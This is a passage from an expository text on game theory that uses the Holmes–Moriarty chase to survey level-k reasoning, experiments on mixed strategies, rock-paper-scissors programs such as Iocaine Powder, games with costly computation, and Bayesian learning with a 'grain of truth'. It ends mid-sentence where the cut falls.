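Level-k reasoning fits the choices of both matchers and evaders. A level-1 matcher expects the evader to toss a coin, so he chooses Top, which would earn him $1.80 on average, over Bottom, which would earn him 60 cents. A level-1 evader expects the matcher to toss a coin, so either choice would earn him 60 cents on average. A level-2 evader expects the matcher to choose Top, so he chooses Right. If about a third of the evaders were at level 1 and picked at random, and the rest were at level 2, 16 per cent would choose Left.

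People are also predictable when the prizes are all equal. In the 1990s Ariel Rubinstein, Amos Tversky and Dana Heller asked people to hide a treasure in one of four boxes in a row, labelled A, B, A and A, and asked others to guess where it was. Both hiders and seekers should choose each box a quarter of the time. Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri (2007) pooled this experiment with similar ones and found that 37 per cent of hiders and 46 per cent of seekers chose the third box. At those rates a seeker finds the treasure about 28 per cent of the time instead of 25, so hiders would have done better to choose at random.

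Crawford and Iriberri assumed that level-0 players, whether hiding or seeking, favour the boxes that stand out. The third of the four boxes stands out least, since it has neither the odd label nor a place at the end. A level-1 hider therefore uses it, and a level-2 seeker looks there. Some level-2 hiders and level-3 seekers choose it too, because at those levels several boxes are equally good. Crawford and Iriberri estimated that 19 per cent of players were at level 1, 32 per cent at level 2, 24 per cent at level 3, 25 per cent at level 4 and none at level 0. With those shares, and if the end boxes attract level 0 most, the model predicts that 35 per cent of hiders and 44 per cent of seekers choose the third box, close to the actual figures. The model explains why both sides favour the third box and why seekers choose it more often.

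### O'Neill's cards

The equilibrium odds in the chase depend on how much each man values each outcome, which an experimenter can't observe. Barry O'Neill (1987) avoided this problem with a game in which players could only win or lose each round. Two players each held an ace, a two, a three and a joker, and each put down one card. Player 1 won if both played jokers or if they played two different cards, neither of them a joker. Otherwise player 2 won. In equilibrium each plays the joker with probability 0.4 and each other card with probability 0.2, and player 1 wins 40 per cent of the rounds.

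O'Neill had 25 pairs play 105 rounds each for five cents a round. Player 1 showed the joker 36 per cent of the time, player 2 showed it 43 per cent of the time, and player 1 won about 41 per cent of the rounds. He took this as strong support for von Neumann's theory.

James Brown and Robert Rosenthal disagreed when they reanalysed the data in 1990. The winning rate is a weak test, because player 1 would have won 43.75 per cent of the rounds even if everyone had picked each card with equal probability. Brown and Rosenthal found that the joker rates differed from 40 per cent by more than chance would explain. Individual players strayed further from the right odds than the averages did, and many players' choices depended on earlier rounds.

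How much this matters depends on whether the same players meet repeatedly. If 40 per cent of all Holmeses always went to Dover and 60 per cent always got off at Canterbury, a Moriarty who met one of them once, as a stranger, could expect a payoff of no more than 40. Only the average frequencies matter in that case, and O'Neill's players were close to the right ones. Over 105 rounds against the same person, however, a player can learn the other's habits. O'Neill's players were safe mainly because their opponents didn't notice the patterns that Brown and Rosenthal later found.

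### Tennis and football

Professional athletes have years of practice, a lot of money at stake, and opponents who do look for patterns. Mark Walker and John Wooders (2001) studied serves in ten matches between leading male tennis players at Wimbledon and other major tournaments. In equilibrium a server should win equally often with serves to the left and to the right, just as Holmes does equally well at either station. Walker and Wooders grouped the points by match, server and the side of the court served from, which gave 40 groups. The winning rates for left and right serves differed significantly, at the 5 per cent level, in only one group, and chance alone would produce about two. But the servers switched between left and right too often for random play, though less than O'Neill's players had switched cards.

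Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and Wooders later studied nearly half a million serves. Their results supported the finding on winning rates for men and, less clearly, for women. They also found that higher-ranked players played closer to what the theory predicts.

A penalty kick closely resembles Moriarty's pursuit of Holmes. The goalkeeper wants to choose the same side as the kicker, and the kicker wants to avoid him. The ball reaches the goal in about a third of a second, so the goalkeeper has to choose before he can see where it will go. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta (2003) collected 1,417 kicks from professional matches and recorded how often each combination of sides led to a goal. A kicker's natural side is the one he reaches by kicking across his body.

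| | Goalkeeper dives to the kicker's natural side | Goalkeeper dives to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to the natural side | 69.9% | 92.9% |
| Kick to the other side | 95.0% | 58.3% |

For penalty kicks, the method that solved the Holmes–Moriarty chase implies that kickers should choose their natural side 61.5 per cent of the time and goalkeepers should dive to that side 58.0 per cent of the time. The actual figures were 60.0 and 57.7 per cent. Kickers scored about equally often on both sides, and individual players' sequences of choices looked random, unlike the sequences of tennis serves.

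Penalty kicks are the best evidence that people can play von Neumann's solution, but they don't show that anyone worked it out by reasoning, because kickers who favour one side have more shots saved there and either change their habits or stop being picked to take penalties. Whether the skill carries over to unfamiliar games is disputed. Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported in 2008 that Spanish professional footballers played O'Neill's card game close to equilibrium, but Steven Levitt, John List and David Reiley found no such transfer in 2010 when they tested other professionals, including American soccer players.

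### The mind-reading machines

Two engineers at Bell Laboratories showed in the 1950s that a very simple machine could exploit the habits of ordinary players. David Hagelbarger built one that played matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. According to Bell Labs' online abstract of his paper, *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (2009), he thought a machine that could adapt to changing conditions might be valuable to the telephone industry. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, then built a smaller version, which he called "A Mind-Reading (?) Machine" in a 1953 memo. Both machines played to match, which is Moriarty's role.

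*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how each machine worked. Shannon's sorted play into eight situations by whether the human had won the play before last, whether he then repeated his choice or switched, and whether he won the last play. For each situation, it stored what the human had done the last two times it arose. If he had repeated his choice both times, or switched both times, the machine predicted that he would do so again. Otherwise it chose at random.

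Hagelbarger's machine used eight similar situations, seen from the machine's side. For each, it kept a counter from −3 to +3 that recorded whether repeating or switching would have won. If the machine had won on both of its last two visits to a situation, it followed the counter. If it had won on one of them, it followed the counter with odds of three to one, and if it had lost on both, it chose at random. The human players usually lost to either machine.

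The engineers connected the two machines through an umpire machine and let them play several thousand games. Shannon's machine, with about half as many relays, won by a ratio of about 55 to 45. When Breazu and colleagues programmed both designs and ran ten games of 200 plays, Shannon's won all ten, by an average of 113 to 87, although Hagelbarger's was ahead in three of them after 50 plays. They also wrote a program that looks for longer repeated patterns, and on average it beat both.

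Both machines played level 1 against whatever habit they had detected, without modelling what the opponent expected, so someone who knew the rules could stay one level ahead. In any of the eight situations, a player facing Shannon's machine can repeat his last choice there, which wins half the time. The machine then has the same choice on record twice in a row and predicts it the next time that situation arises, so he does the opposite and wins for certain. Alternating wins 75 per cent of all plays, but the player must keep track of eight situations at once, which is much easier for a machine than for a person.

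### Iocaine Powder

A program that looks only for patterns has no defence against an opponent that uses the same predictor to work out the program's next move. Dan Egnor dealt with this in his rock-paper-scissors program Iocaine Powder, which he named after the poison in *The Princess Bride*, where two men match wits over which cup is safe to drink.

Bozsolik, in *Opponent Modelling in RoShamBo*, explains the method, which comes down to these steps in each round:

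1. Predict the opponent's next move from the record. One predictor picks his most frequent move so far, and another finds earlier stretches of play that match the most recent rounds and sees what he did next.
2. Run the same predictors with the two players' places exchanged, which gives the move that an equally good opponent would predict for Iocaine Powder.
3. Turn each pair of predictions into six candidate moves, one for each depth of second-guessing.
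4. Score every candidate on how it would have done in past rounds, whether or not the program used it, and play the one with the best score.

The six candidates correspond to levels 1 to 6. Suppose that both predictions are rock:

| Level | What the opponent would do | Iocaine Powder's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow his own habit and play rock | Paper |
| 2 | Expect rock from Iocaine Powder and play paper | Scissors |
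| 3 | Expect the level-1 paper and play scissors | Rock |
| 4 | Expect the level-2 scissors and play rock | Paper |
| 5 | Expect the level-3 rock and play paper | Scissors |
| 6 | Expect the level-4 paper and play scissors | Rock |

At level 7, the opponent would expect scissors, the level-5 move, and play rock, so the reply is paper again, as at level 1. Lu also notes in *Rock Paper Scissors algorithms* that another round of second-guessing leads back to the start. The endless chain therefore repeats after six entries, and in the chase, which has two stations instead of three gestures, it would repeat after four.

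The cycle limits the levels to a manageable number but gives no reason to prefer one of them, since each gesture appears twice in the table. Iocaine Powder chooses a level by comparing how well each would have done in past rounds. If the opponent has been thinking at level 2, the level-3 candidate will have won most often, and the program follows it until another candidate does better. Because opponents change their methods, the program also compares scores over the last 10, 100 and 1,000 rounds, and uses whichever span has worked best. One of its predictors is random guessing. Against an opponent who can anticipate all the others, random guessing ends up with the best record and the program plays at random, which limits its losses.

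Egnor entered the program in the first international contest for such programs, which Darse Billings organised in September 1999. Each match had 1,000 rounds. The program won all 25 tournaments of the open competition, according to a verdict quoted in Boing Boing (2002). It came third in the next contest, in July 2000, according to the International Computer Games Association (ICGA) page *Roshambo*. The winner, Andrzej Nagorko's Greenberg, extended Egnor's method with better predictors.

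Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, tested 43 programs from these contests against one another. Iocaine Powder won an average of 255 more rounds per match than it lost, second only to Greenberg's 288. No program in the group beat it by more than 5 rounds a match on average. Random play would have gained nothing, even against the weak entries the organisers had deliberately included. But a program that tries to exploit others can itself be predicted. Lanctot and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the contestants' moves, and the networks were right between 48 and 94 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing.

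Iocaine Powder doesn't escape the regress against an opponent built to beat it, because that opponent can predict its rule for choosing a level. An opponent who has its code can run it, as the follower runs Holmes's program, and beat the move it chooses, at least until Iocaine Powder starts choosing at random. Bozsolik expects that a program written to do this would succeed.

### Choosing level 0

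Level-k reasoning ends the chain at level 0, so the modeler has to decide what a level-0 player does. Schipper and Zhou call any such assumption "necessarily ad hoc", because the model doesn't supply it. They also admit that they don't know how the levels relate to actual thinking, and suggest "level-k best response" as a better name.

The assumption about level 0 matters in the chase. Suppose a level-0 player tosses a fair coin instead of staying on the train. A level-1 Moriarty then goes to Dover, where he averages 50, compared with 25 at Canterbury. A level-1 Holmes also goes to Dover, where he loses an average of 25, compared with 50 at Canterbury. These were the level-0 choices in the earlier table, so every row shifts to the next higher level. The same choice to get off at Canterbury now puts Holmes at level 2 or 3 instead of 1 or 2.

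If level 0 can be chosen freely, the model can explain any choice in the chase. Going on to Dover is a level-1 choice if Holmes starts by believing that Moriarty will wait at Canterbury, and getting off at Canterbury is one if he starts with the opposite belief. Schipper and Zhou prove that this holds for every choice that common knowledge of rationality doesn't exclude. Economists must therefore fix level 0 before they look at the results. Random numbers are a natural choice for Nagel's game, but the attraction of conspicuous boxes is harder to specify in advance. In 2014, Shaun Hargreaves Heap, David Rojo Arjona and Robert Sugden tested whether the same level-0 behaviour could explain hide-and-seek as well as games in which both players want to match or both want to differ. It couldn't, which suggests that the model fit hide-and-seek well partly because researchers were free to choose level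 0.

Shannon's machine and Iocaine Powder avoid the problem by inferring the opponent's basic habits from his past moves, but this requires many rounds against the same opponent. Holmes and Moriarty race for the coast only once, and neither has a record of what the other does when not trying to outguess him.

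## Games in which thinking has a cost (1986–2015)

In most theories of the chase, Holmes and Moriarty may run out of time or stop early, but a further step of prediction never lowers either's payoff. The American statistician Leonard Savage questioned such an assumption in 1967, in a passage quoted at the start of Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (1991). Savage imagined someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Under standard decision theory, he should calculate the digit, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?"

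If each step of thinking lowers a man's payoff, he has a reason to stop when another step would lose him more than it could gain him. But he must then decide how much thinking is worthwhile, which also takes thought, so the regress of mutual prediction may not end.

### Programs with a price

*Game Theory with Costly Computation* (Halpern and Pass, 2008) opens with a one-player game. The player sees an odd number and can either say whether it is prime or decline to answer. He gets $2 for a right answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and gets $1 for declining. Under ordinary game theory, he should work out the answer however long the number is, because the theory assumes that calculation doesn't reduce his payoff. But most people would take the dollar if the number were long enough.

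Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, two computer scientists at Cornell University, built such costs into the definition of a game. In a machine game, as Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, define it, play goes as follows:

1. Each player chooses a program, in the form of a Turing machine.
2. The program receives the player's private information, such as the number to test, and a string of random coin tosses. It then produces an action.
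3. A complexity function gives each run of the program a number, which may measure its running time, its memory, its length or its use of coin tosses.
4. Each player's payoff depends on everyone's private information, actions and complexity numbers.

A player may therefore want to finish before his opponent as well as save effort. An equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player can raise his average payoff, after charges, by switching programs.

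In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Rubinstein (1986) had already let players choose simple machines and prefer the one with the fewest internal states among those that earn the same payoff. He did not model the effort of working out which machine is best.

In one version of the prime-number game, a program that prints a fixed answer costs nothing, and a program that tests the number costs 2. Testing then gives a payoff of at most 0 and declining gives 1, so the best program always declines. But if the player knew in advance which number he would get, the best program would print the right answer without testing the number. He would have to know the answer to choose that program, and the model assigns no cost to knowing it.

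The same thing happens in the chase. In the basic model, programs don't read each other, so Moriarty can't use the follower, which runs Holmes's program and goes to the same station. If Holmes's program always goes to Dover, Moriarty's best reply is a program that simply prints "Dover". This program makes no prediction and has the lowest possible cost. The model counts only the cost of running it and leaves out the work of predicting Holmes's choice.

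### A charge for drawing lots

Halpern and Pass's main example is rock-paper-scissors, in which the winner of a round gains 1 point and the loser loses 1 point. They subtract 1 point from a player whose program always plays the same gesture and 2 points from a player whose program uses chance, and the resulting game has no equilibrium.

To see why, suppose there is one and the first player's program uses chance. His average winnings are a weighted average of what rock, paper and scissors would each win against the second player's program. At least one gesture must do as well as that average, so he could always play it, win at least as much and save a point. So neither player uses chance in equilibrium. But if each always plays one gesture, at least one player could do better by switching to the gesture that beats the other's.

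In Halpern and Pass's proof, the player switches to whatever beats his opponent's likeliest gesture. That is enough when the surcharge is a full point, but it isn't always the best reply. Against an opponent who plays rock 41 per cent of the time, paper 19 per cent and scissors 40 per cent, paper wins an average of 0.01 points and rock wins 0.21. When the surcharge is very small, the player must switch to the gesture with the highest average score for the proof to work.

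Nash's theorem doesn't apply here because its proof needs payoffs that change continuously with the probabilities, and these payoffs jump. A program that plays rock all but one time in a million still incurs the full penalty for randomizing, and avoids it only if it stops randomizing entirely.

Equilibrium can also fail when programs may randomise without penalty up to a limit. Suppose that each step of computation after the first 10,000 reduces the player's payoff. A program that always stops within 10,000 steps can use at most 10,000 coin tosses, so the probability of each gesture is a whole number divided by a power of 2, which can't equal one third. A player can get exact thirds by tossing a coin twice, letting three of the four results stand for the three gestures and starting again after two tails. But two tails could come up any number of times in a row, so he would sometimes exceed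 the limit. Against an opponent who plays exact thirds, he could do just as well with a fixed gesture and avoid the penalty. If neither player ever exceeds the limit, both have slightly wrong odds, and each can exploit the other's.

The chase has the same difficulty, since three fifths isn't a whole number divided by a power of 2 either. But ten tosses can make the error tiny. If Holmes lets 410 of the 1,024 possible results mean Dover, Moriarty can average at most 40.04 instead of 40. Using the urn with five tickets instead of coins would avoid the error, since it gives exact fifths.

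### The chase with a surcharge

Penalising randomisation causes trouble whatever the source of chance. Halpern and Pass don't discuss the chase, so the figures below illustrate their method with the standard payoffs. Suppose a player loses *c* points more for using a program that relies on chance than for using one that doesn't. The table begins with von Neumann's 60/40 solution, and in each later row one man has made the change described in the row above.

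| Moriarty | Holmes | Moriarty's payoff | Holmes's payoff | Who can gain by switching, and how much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draws lots | Draws lots | 40 − *c* | −40 − *c* | Holmes, by getting off at Canterbury without a draw: *c* |
| Draws lots | Canterbury | 40 − *c* | −40 | Moriarty, by waiting at Canterbury: 60 + *c* |
| Canterbury | Canterbury | 100 | −100 | Holmes, by going on to Dover: 150 |
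| Canterbury | Dover | −50 | 50 | Moriarty, by going on to Dover: 150 |
| Dover | Dover | 100 | −100 | Holmes, by getting off at Canterbury: 100 |
| Dover | Canterbury | 0 | 0 | Moriarty, by waiting at Canterbury: 100 |

The last change leads back to the third row, so the two men are in Morgenstern's circle again because Holmes wanted to save *c* points. The same proof as in rock-paper-scissors shows that this happens for any *c* above zero.

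The 60/40 solution survives as an approximate equilibrium, a pair of programs from which neither man can gain more than a stated amount by switching. Here that amount is *c*, the surcharge he avoids by not using chance. As long as *c* is below 100, every other pair leaves someone more than *c* to gain. A man who uses chance can gain at least *c* by stopping, and more unless his odds were already a best reply. If both men make definite choices, one of them can always gain at least 100 points by switching.

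Whether Holmes should skip the draw to avoid the surcharge depends on how likely Moriarty is to notice. If Moriarty notices and waits at Canterbury with probability *r*, and otherwise keeps to his own draw, Holmes loses an average of 40 + 60*r*. If Holmes draws lots, he loses an average of 40 + *c*. With a surcharge of 1 point, he should therefore draw lots if Moriarty has more than one chance in 60 of noticing. A Moriarty who reasons as Holmes does has a much better chance than that.

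Halpern and Pass offer another defence of approximate equilibria. Changing one's program may take effort, and if that costs more than *c*, the 60/40 solution becomes an exact equilibrium. But such costs can turn any pair of computable strategies into an equilibrium. Doyle's ending, in which only Moriarty would want to change, becomes one if abandoning the plan to go to Dover costs him more than 100 points. Halpern and Pass accept this and reply that people really do keep to plans they know aren't the best, because changing them is a nuisance. That is true, but an explanation that can fit every outcome needs an independent measure of the cost, and they suggest experiments to find one.

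### What a prediction is worth

Deducting points for prediction has the opposite effect, because it protects Holmes when he chooses his station by lot. Foreseeing the station he has drawn is worth 60 points to Moriarty, so Moriarty should give up no more than 60 points to predict it.

A less reliable prediction is worth less. Suppose that a program names Holmes's station correctly with probability *a*, whichever station it is, and that Moriarty goes where it points. His average payoff before charges is

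0.4 × [100*a* − 50(1 − *a*)] + 0.6 × 100*a* = 120*a* − 20.

If the program is right half the time, he gets the usual 40. Each percentage point of accuracy above 50 adds 1.2 points, so a program that takes 12 points to run is worth running only if it is right more than 60 per cent of the time.

If Moriarty keeps choosing his station by lot, a perfect forecast of his choice is also worth 60 points to Holmes, raising Holmes's average from −40 to 20. If Moriarty knows that Holmes has the forecast, its value falls to 40, because Moriarty will always go to Dover.

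Halpern and Pass use the computational effort of prediction to explain why tennis players can get away with serving in slightly predictable patterns. In their model, the server has only a few truly random coin tosses for a long match. He stretches them with a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short random string into a long one that looks random to anyone with limited computing power. The receiver may try to guess each serve, winning a point if he is right and losing one if he is wrong, but the model deducts a small amount from his score for trying. Suppose that there are 1,000 serves and that the best guessing program he can run is right 50.01 per cent of the time. He would gain an average of 0.2 points over the whole match, so even a 1-point deduction would make guessing a bad idea. The server therefore keeps using his generator and the receiver doesn't guess, since neither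 would gain by changing.

Budinich and Fortnow (2011), in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*, worked out how much true randomness players need when they can compute without limit. If the evader has 80 random coin tosses for 100 rounds, the matcher can list every sequence of moves the evader's program might produce, at most 2⁸⁰ of them. In each round the matcher plays the move that most of the remaining sequences contain, then crosses out the sequences that were wrong. If the sequences split evenly, he only breaks even on average but halves his list, which can happen at most 80 times. If they all agree, he is certain to win the round. Budinich and Fortnow prove that he averages at least 0.2 points a round, with 1 point at stake in each.

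Nobody could go through 2⁸⁰ sequences in practice. Budinich and Fortnow show that when both players have realistic limits on their computing time, far fewer random tosses are enough for an approximate equilibrium if and only if one-way functions exist. A computer can calculate these functions easily but can't feasibly reverse them. Much of cryptography depends on one-way functions, though nobody has proved that they exist.

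Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, extended these results to all two-player zero-sum games, including a chase that the two men repeat. In an exact equilibrium, each man must make a new 60/40 draw for every chase. Each draw uses about 0.97 bits of randomness (a fair coin toss uses one), so each man would need about 97 bits for a hundred chases. If one-way functions don't exist and a man generates his draws from a short seed, an efficient program can learn enough about the seed from his play to gain an advantage over him.

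Extra memory can help a player very little. Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studied repeated zero-sum games between machines with finitely many internal states. Even if one machine has, for example, the cube of the other's number of states, the value of the repeated game approaches that of a single round as both machines grow. Moriarty's average would approach 40 points per chase, even though he could remember far more than Holmes.

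### When randomising is free

Halpern and Pass also prove that a machine game has an equilibrium under the following conditions:

- Each player chooses from a finite set of programs that don't use chance, or uses a program that picks one of them at random.
- The players' private information can take only finitely many forms.
- A computer can calculate all the payoffs and probabilities in the game to any accuracy.
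- Randomising is free, so a player who picks a program at random pays only for the program he ends up running.

The proof treats each program as a pure strategy and subtracts its charges from the payoffs. The result is an ordinary finite game, which has an equilibrium in mixed strategies by Nash's theorem. However, some games have equilibria only with irrational probabilities, so Halpern and Pass use a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski to prove that at least one equilibrium has probabilities that a computer can calculate to any accuracy.

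A program can then choose at random with those odds by tossing a coin for each binary digit of a number between 0 and 1. In the chase, Holmes goes to Dover if the number is below 0.4. If the first digit is 1, the number is at least 0.5 and he gets off at Canterbury. If the first two digits are both 0, it is at most 0.25 and he goes to Dover. Otherwise he keeps tossing until the digits show which side of 0.4 the number is on. He needs two tosses on average, but no fixed number of tosses is always enough, so the theorem has to assume that the whole draw is free, not just its first 10,000 steps.

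Under these conditions, the game still has an equilibrium when players lose points for the programs they use, though the probabilities change. Suppose Holmes loses 5 points for the effort of getting off at Canterbury. In equilibrium he still goes to Dover with probability 0.4, but Moriarty now goes there with probability 0.62 instead of 0.6. Holmes's average loss rises from 40 to 43, while Moriarty still averages 40.

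Costless randomising is a strong assumption for people, who find it hard to behave randomly. Halpern and Pass point out that Aumann's reading of mixed strategies as beliefs would justify it, since nobody then actually randomises and no cost arises. But the beliefs would still need an explanation. In either case, the equilibrium comes from von Neumann's mixed strategies, not from the cost of thinking.

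A cost of thinking can also stop a chain of reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. When they play a known number of rounds, each should betray in the last one, because nobody can punish him afterwards. Foreseeing this, each should betray in the round before, and so on back to the first. Halpern and Pass consider tit for tat, a program that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. It needs no memory, but a program that betrays only in the last round needs memory to count the rounds. In their example the late betrayal gains 2 points. If there are 100 rounds and each counts for 5 per cent less than the one before, that gain is worth about 0.012 points at the start. If the charge for memory is larger than that, both players using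 tit for tat is an equilibrium.

The chain of reasoning breaks there because one more step gains a player almost nothing, and once neither player takes it, both are content to cooperate. In the chase, each further correct step gains 100 or 150 points, every time round the circle. Only a very large penalty for thinking would stop two men who make definite choices, and it would stop them at whatever point in the circle they had reached.

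### Deciding how long to think

Suppose now that Moriarty can buy clues to the ticket Holmes has drawn. Each clue names the right station with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and takes 4 points' worth of effort to interpret. Moriarty follows the majority. (The example adapts one in which Halpern and Pass explain why people give too much weight to first impressions: after a while, another piece of evidence isn't worth the trouble of taking in.)

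| Clues | Chance that the majority is right | Moriarty's average payoff before charges | After charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 70.0% | 64.0 | 60.0 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 74.1 | 62.1 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 80.4 | 60.4 |
| 7 | 87.4% | 84.9 | 56.9 |

Moriarty can do better than always buying three by buying the third only when the first two disagree, since it can't change the majority when they agree. This raises his average to 64.4. Finding this improvement took more thought, but the table doesn't include the cost of that thought. If comparing plans has a cost, Moriarty has to decide how many to compare, and then how long to spend on that decision.

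This second regress would arise even if Holmes chose by tossing a coin. Lipman illustrates it with a person who can take either $100 or a bet on a 500-digit number that pays nothing if the number is prime and $200 if it isn't. He can read the number, but he doesn't know whether it is prime, so he treats both possibilities as open even though logic rules one of them out. He could choose at once or calculate first. He may not know how long the calculation will take, and there may be ways to find that out too, such as buying a book of algorithms. Each new option brings new uncertainty, which he may again have ways to reduce.

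Lipman looks for a fixed point, a list of options that already includes every way of reducing the uncertainty about the options on the list. Going up through levels one, two, three and so on doesn't generally reach it, because a plan might begin with a calculation from the first level, continue with one from the second, and keep moving up a level for as long as it runs. No single level contains such a plan. Lipman therefore combines all the numbered levels into a new starting point and continues from there, repeating this step as often as necessary. He proves that the list eventually stops growing.

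Lipman's proof needs a limit on how many aspects of the uncertainty a single calculation can examine. Without one, there would be at least as many calculations as there are sets of possible states of the world. A collection always has more subsets than members, so the description of the uncertainty could never be large enough to cover all the calculations. This reasoning is related to the diagonal argument.

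Lipman argues that, at the fixed point, it is consistent to assume that someone with limited powers of reasoning chooses the best option as he sees it. His perceptions already take account of every way he might improve them, so he has no reason to choose anything else. This answers the charge that theories of costly thinking contradict themselves by assuming that a poor reasoner chooses perfectly how to reason.

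Lipman's construction gives Moriarty little help, however, because the economist who builds the model, rather than Moriarty, works through the levels. The proof shows that a suitable list exists without showing how to construct it, and it takes Moriarty's perceptions as given. He does whatever looks best to him, whether that is buying three clues or going straight to Dover. Lipman compares his construction with the belief systems of Mertens and Zamir, and it has a similar limitation. It gives a consistent description of someone who has stopped thinking but doesn't explain why he stopped where he did. Lipman also notes that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

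Halpern and Pass acknowledge the same gap in machine games. They assume that players understand what every program does and costs, and they attach no cost to working out which program is best. They think this suits players with enough experience or a good theory of the game. For other cases, they suggest starting each player with a few programs he understands, including a "thinking" program that may find him more programs or better estimates. He could then make the best choice at every moment given what he knows so far, but he would still have to judge whether more thinking was worthwhile before knowing what it would turn up.

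When each step of a program reduces the player's payoff, the regress of mutual prediction therefore moves to the choice of program. Holmes may choose a program that takes very few steps, but each man's best program depends on the other's. If choosing a program doesn't reduce the payoff, each man can work through the whole circle before the programs start. If it does, each has to predict how much reasoning the other will put into choosing.

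## Learners with consistent beliefs about each other (1993–2025)

Opponents who meet repeatedly can each begin with a guess about how the other plays and correct it after every meeting, instead of working out the other's reasoning in advance. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that players who learn this way come to predict each other accurately, as long as their first guesses don't rule out the truth. Players would then learn from experience the correct expectations that Morgenstern thought impossible. But researchers took more than twenty years to find a rich set of beliefs that meets this condition in games like the chase.

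The chase has to change a little for this purpose. Holmes and Moriarty now repeat it without end, so a meeting costs Holmes 100 points but not his life. (At von Neumann's odds, a mortal Holmes would have about one chance in 700 of surviving the first ten chases.)

### A grain of truth

In a repeated game, a strategy gives the probability of choosing each station after every possible record of earlier chases. Each man starts by assigning probabilities to the strategies the other might be using. He knows his own payoffs, sees every past choice, and values later payoffs somewhat less than earlier ones. He always makes a best reply to his current beliefs. After each chase he updates them by Bayes's rule, which shifts probability towards the strategies that made the other man's choice more likely.

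A player's beliefs contain what Kalai and Lehrer call a grain of truth if they give positive probability, however small, to the opponent's actual strategy. If both players' beliefs meet this condition, each player eventually predicts future play accurately, and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

A small example shows why a grain of truth is enough for learning. Suppose that Holmes's strategy always picks a definite station and that Moriarty initially gives this strategy a probability of 1 per cent. Whenever Holmes goes to a station that Moriarty thought no more likely than the other, Bayes's rule at least doubles the probability of Holmes's actual strategy. A seventh doubling would take that probability past 100 per cent, so Moriarty can misjudge Holmes in this way at most six times, however long the series lasts.

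If Holmes's beliefs also contain a grain of truth, however, he learns to predict Moriarty just as well. The two men can't both keep making definite choices that the other foresees, so they have to end up choosing at random. But a best reply never requires a random draw, so it is hard to see how two such men could come to use the strategies the theorem requires.

In some games the condition is easy to meet. Kalai and Lehrer's example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player considers only strategies of cooperating until a certain round, or until the other betrays, and then betraying for ever. Whatever probabilities a player gives to the possible rounds, his best reply is to cooperate until the other seems likely to betray soon, and then to betray first. That strategy is of the same kind, so each player's beliefs cover what the other does. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016)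 point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that this no longer works if the players also consider tit for tat. Some beliefs then have a best reply that the players don't consider.

### Beliefs that leave out the believer

The chase runs into the same trouble with the most natural beliefs. Suppose that each man thinks the other draws lots with fixed odds, and at first considers all odds equally likely. If Holmes has gone to Dover *k* times in *n* chases, Moriarty puts the probability that he will go there next at (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Moriarty goes to Dover if this estimate is above 0.4. Holmes makes the same kind of estimate and goes to Dover if it is below 0.6. Their choices are then as follows (in the fourth chase Moriarty's estimate is exactly 0.4, and he stays on his train):

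| Chases | Moriarty goes to | Holmes goes to | Moriarty's payoff each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dover | Dover | 100 |
| 2–4 | Dover | Canterbury | 0 |
| 5–7 | Canterbury | Canterbury | 100 |
| 8–10 | Canterbury | Dover | −50 |
| 11–16 | Dover | Dover | 100 |
| 17–26 | Dover | Canterbury | 0 |

This pattern repeats Morgenstern's circle, in runs that grow longer as the record of past choices grows. Each man believes that the other chooses at random, though neither ever does. Their beliefs contain no grain of truth, because each man rules out the strategy the other actually uses.

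Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, use beliefs of this kind to show how easily the condition fails. They also warn that an observer might not notice the failure, because learning rules like this one bring the long-run frequencies to the equilibrium odds. The players still forecast badly, because on any given day each expects the other to choose a station at random when the other is certain to go to a particular one.

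The American economist John Nachbar showed in 1997 that the problem isn't confined to this choice of beliefs. His result covers repeated games in which no choice is always at least as good as the others and the max-min for definite choices is below the min-max. In the chase these figures are 0 and 100. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise his result as a list of four conditions that no set of strategies can meet at once:

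- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other.
- **Caution and symmetry:** if a strategy is in the set, so are simple variations of it, such as the same strategy with the stations swapped.
- **Purity:** for every random strategy in the set, there is a definite one that only ever makes choices to which the random one gives at least some minimum probability.
- **Consistency:** each player always has at least an approximate best reply in the set.

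Roughly, the argument for the chase starts by supposing that the set contains Moriarty's best reply to his beliefs. By purity, it also contains a definite strategy that does about as well by those beliefs. Swapping the stations turns this into a strategy for Holmes that always takes him where Moriarty doesn't go, and by symmetry Holmes may be using it. Moriarty then never gets more than 0. But if he learns to predict Holmes, he can get 100 every time, so his strategy wasn't a best reply. Holmes here resembles the opponent in the diagonal argument, which defeats programs by doing the opposite of what they predict.

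### Payoffs that only one player knows

Nachbar's conditions restrict what the players believe. Foster and Young's theorem has no such restriction, and applies to any way of learning from past choices. They illustrate it with matching pennies played for treats. Two heads win player A an ice cream, two tails win him a milk shake, and B wins a coke or a bag of chips when the coins differ. Neither player knows exactly how much the other enjoys each treat. The theorem assumes the following:

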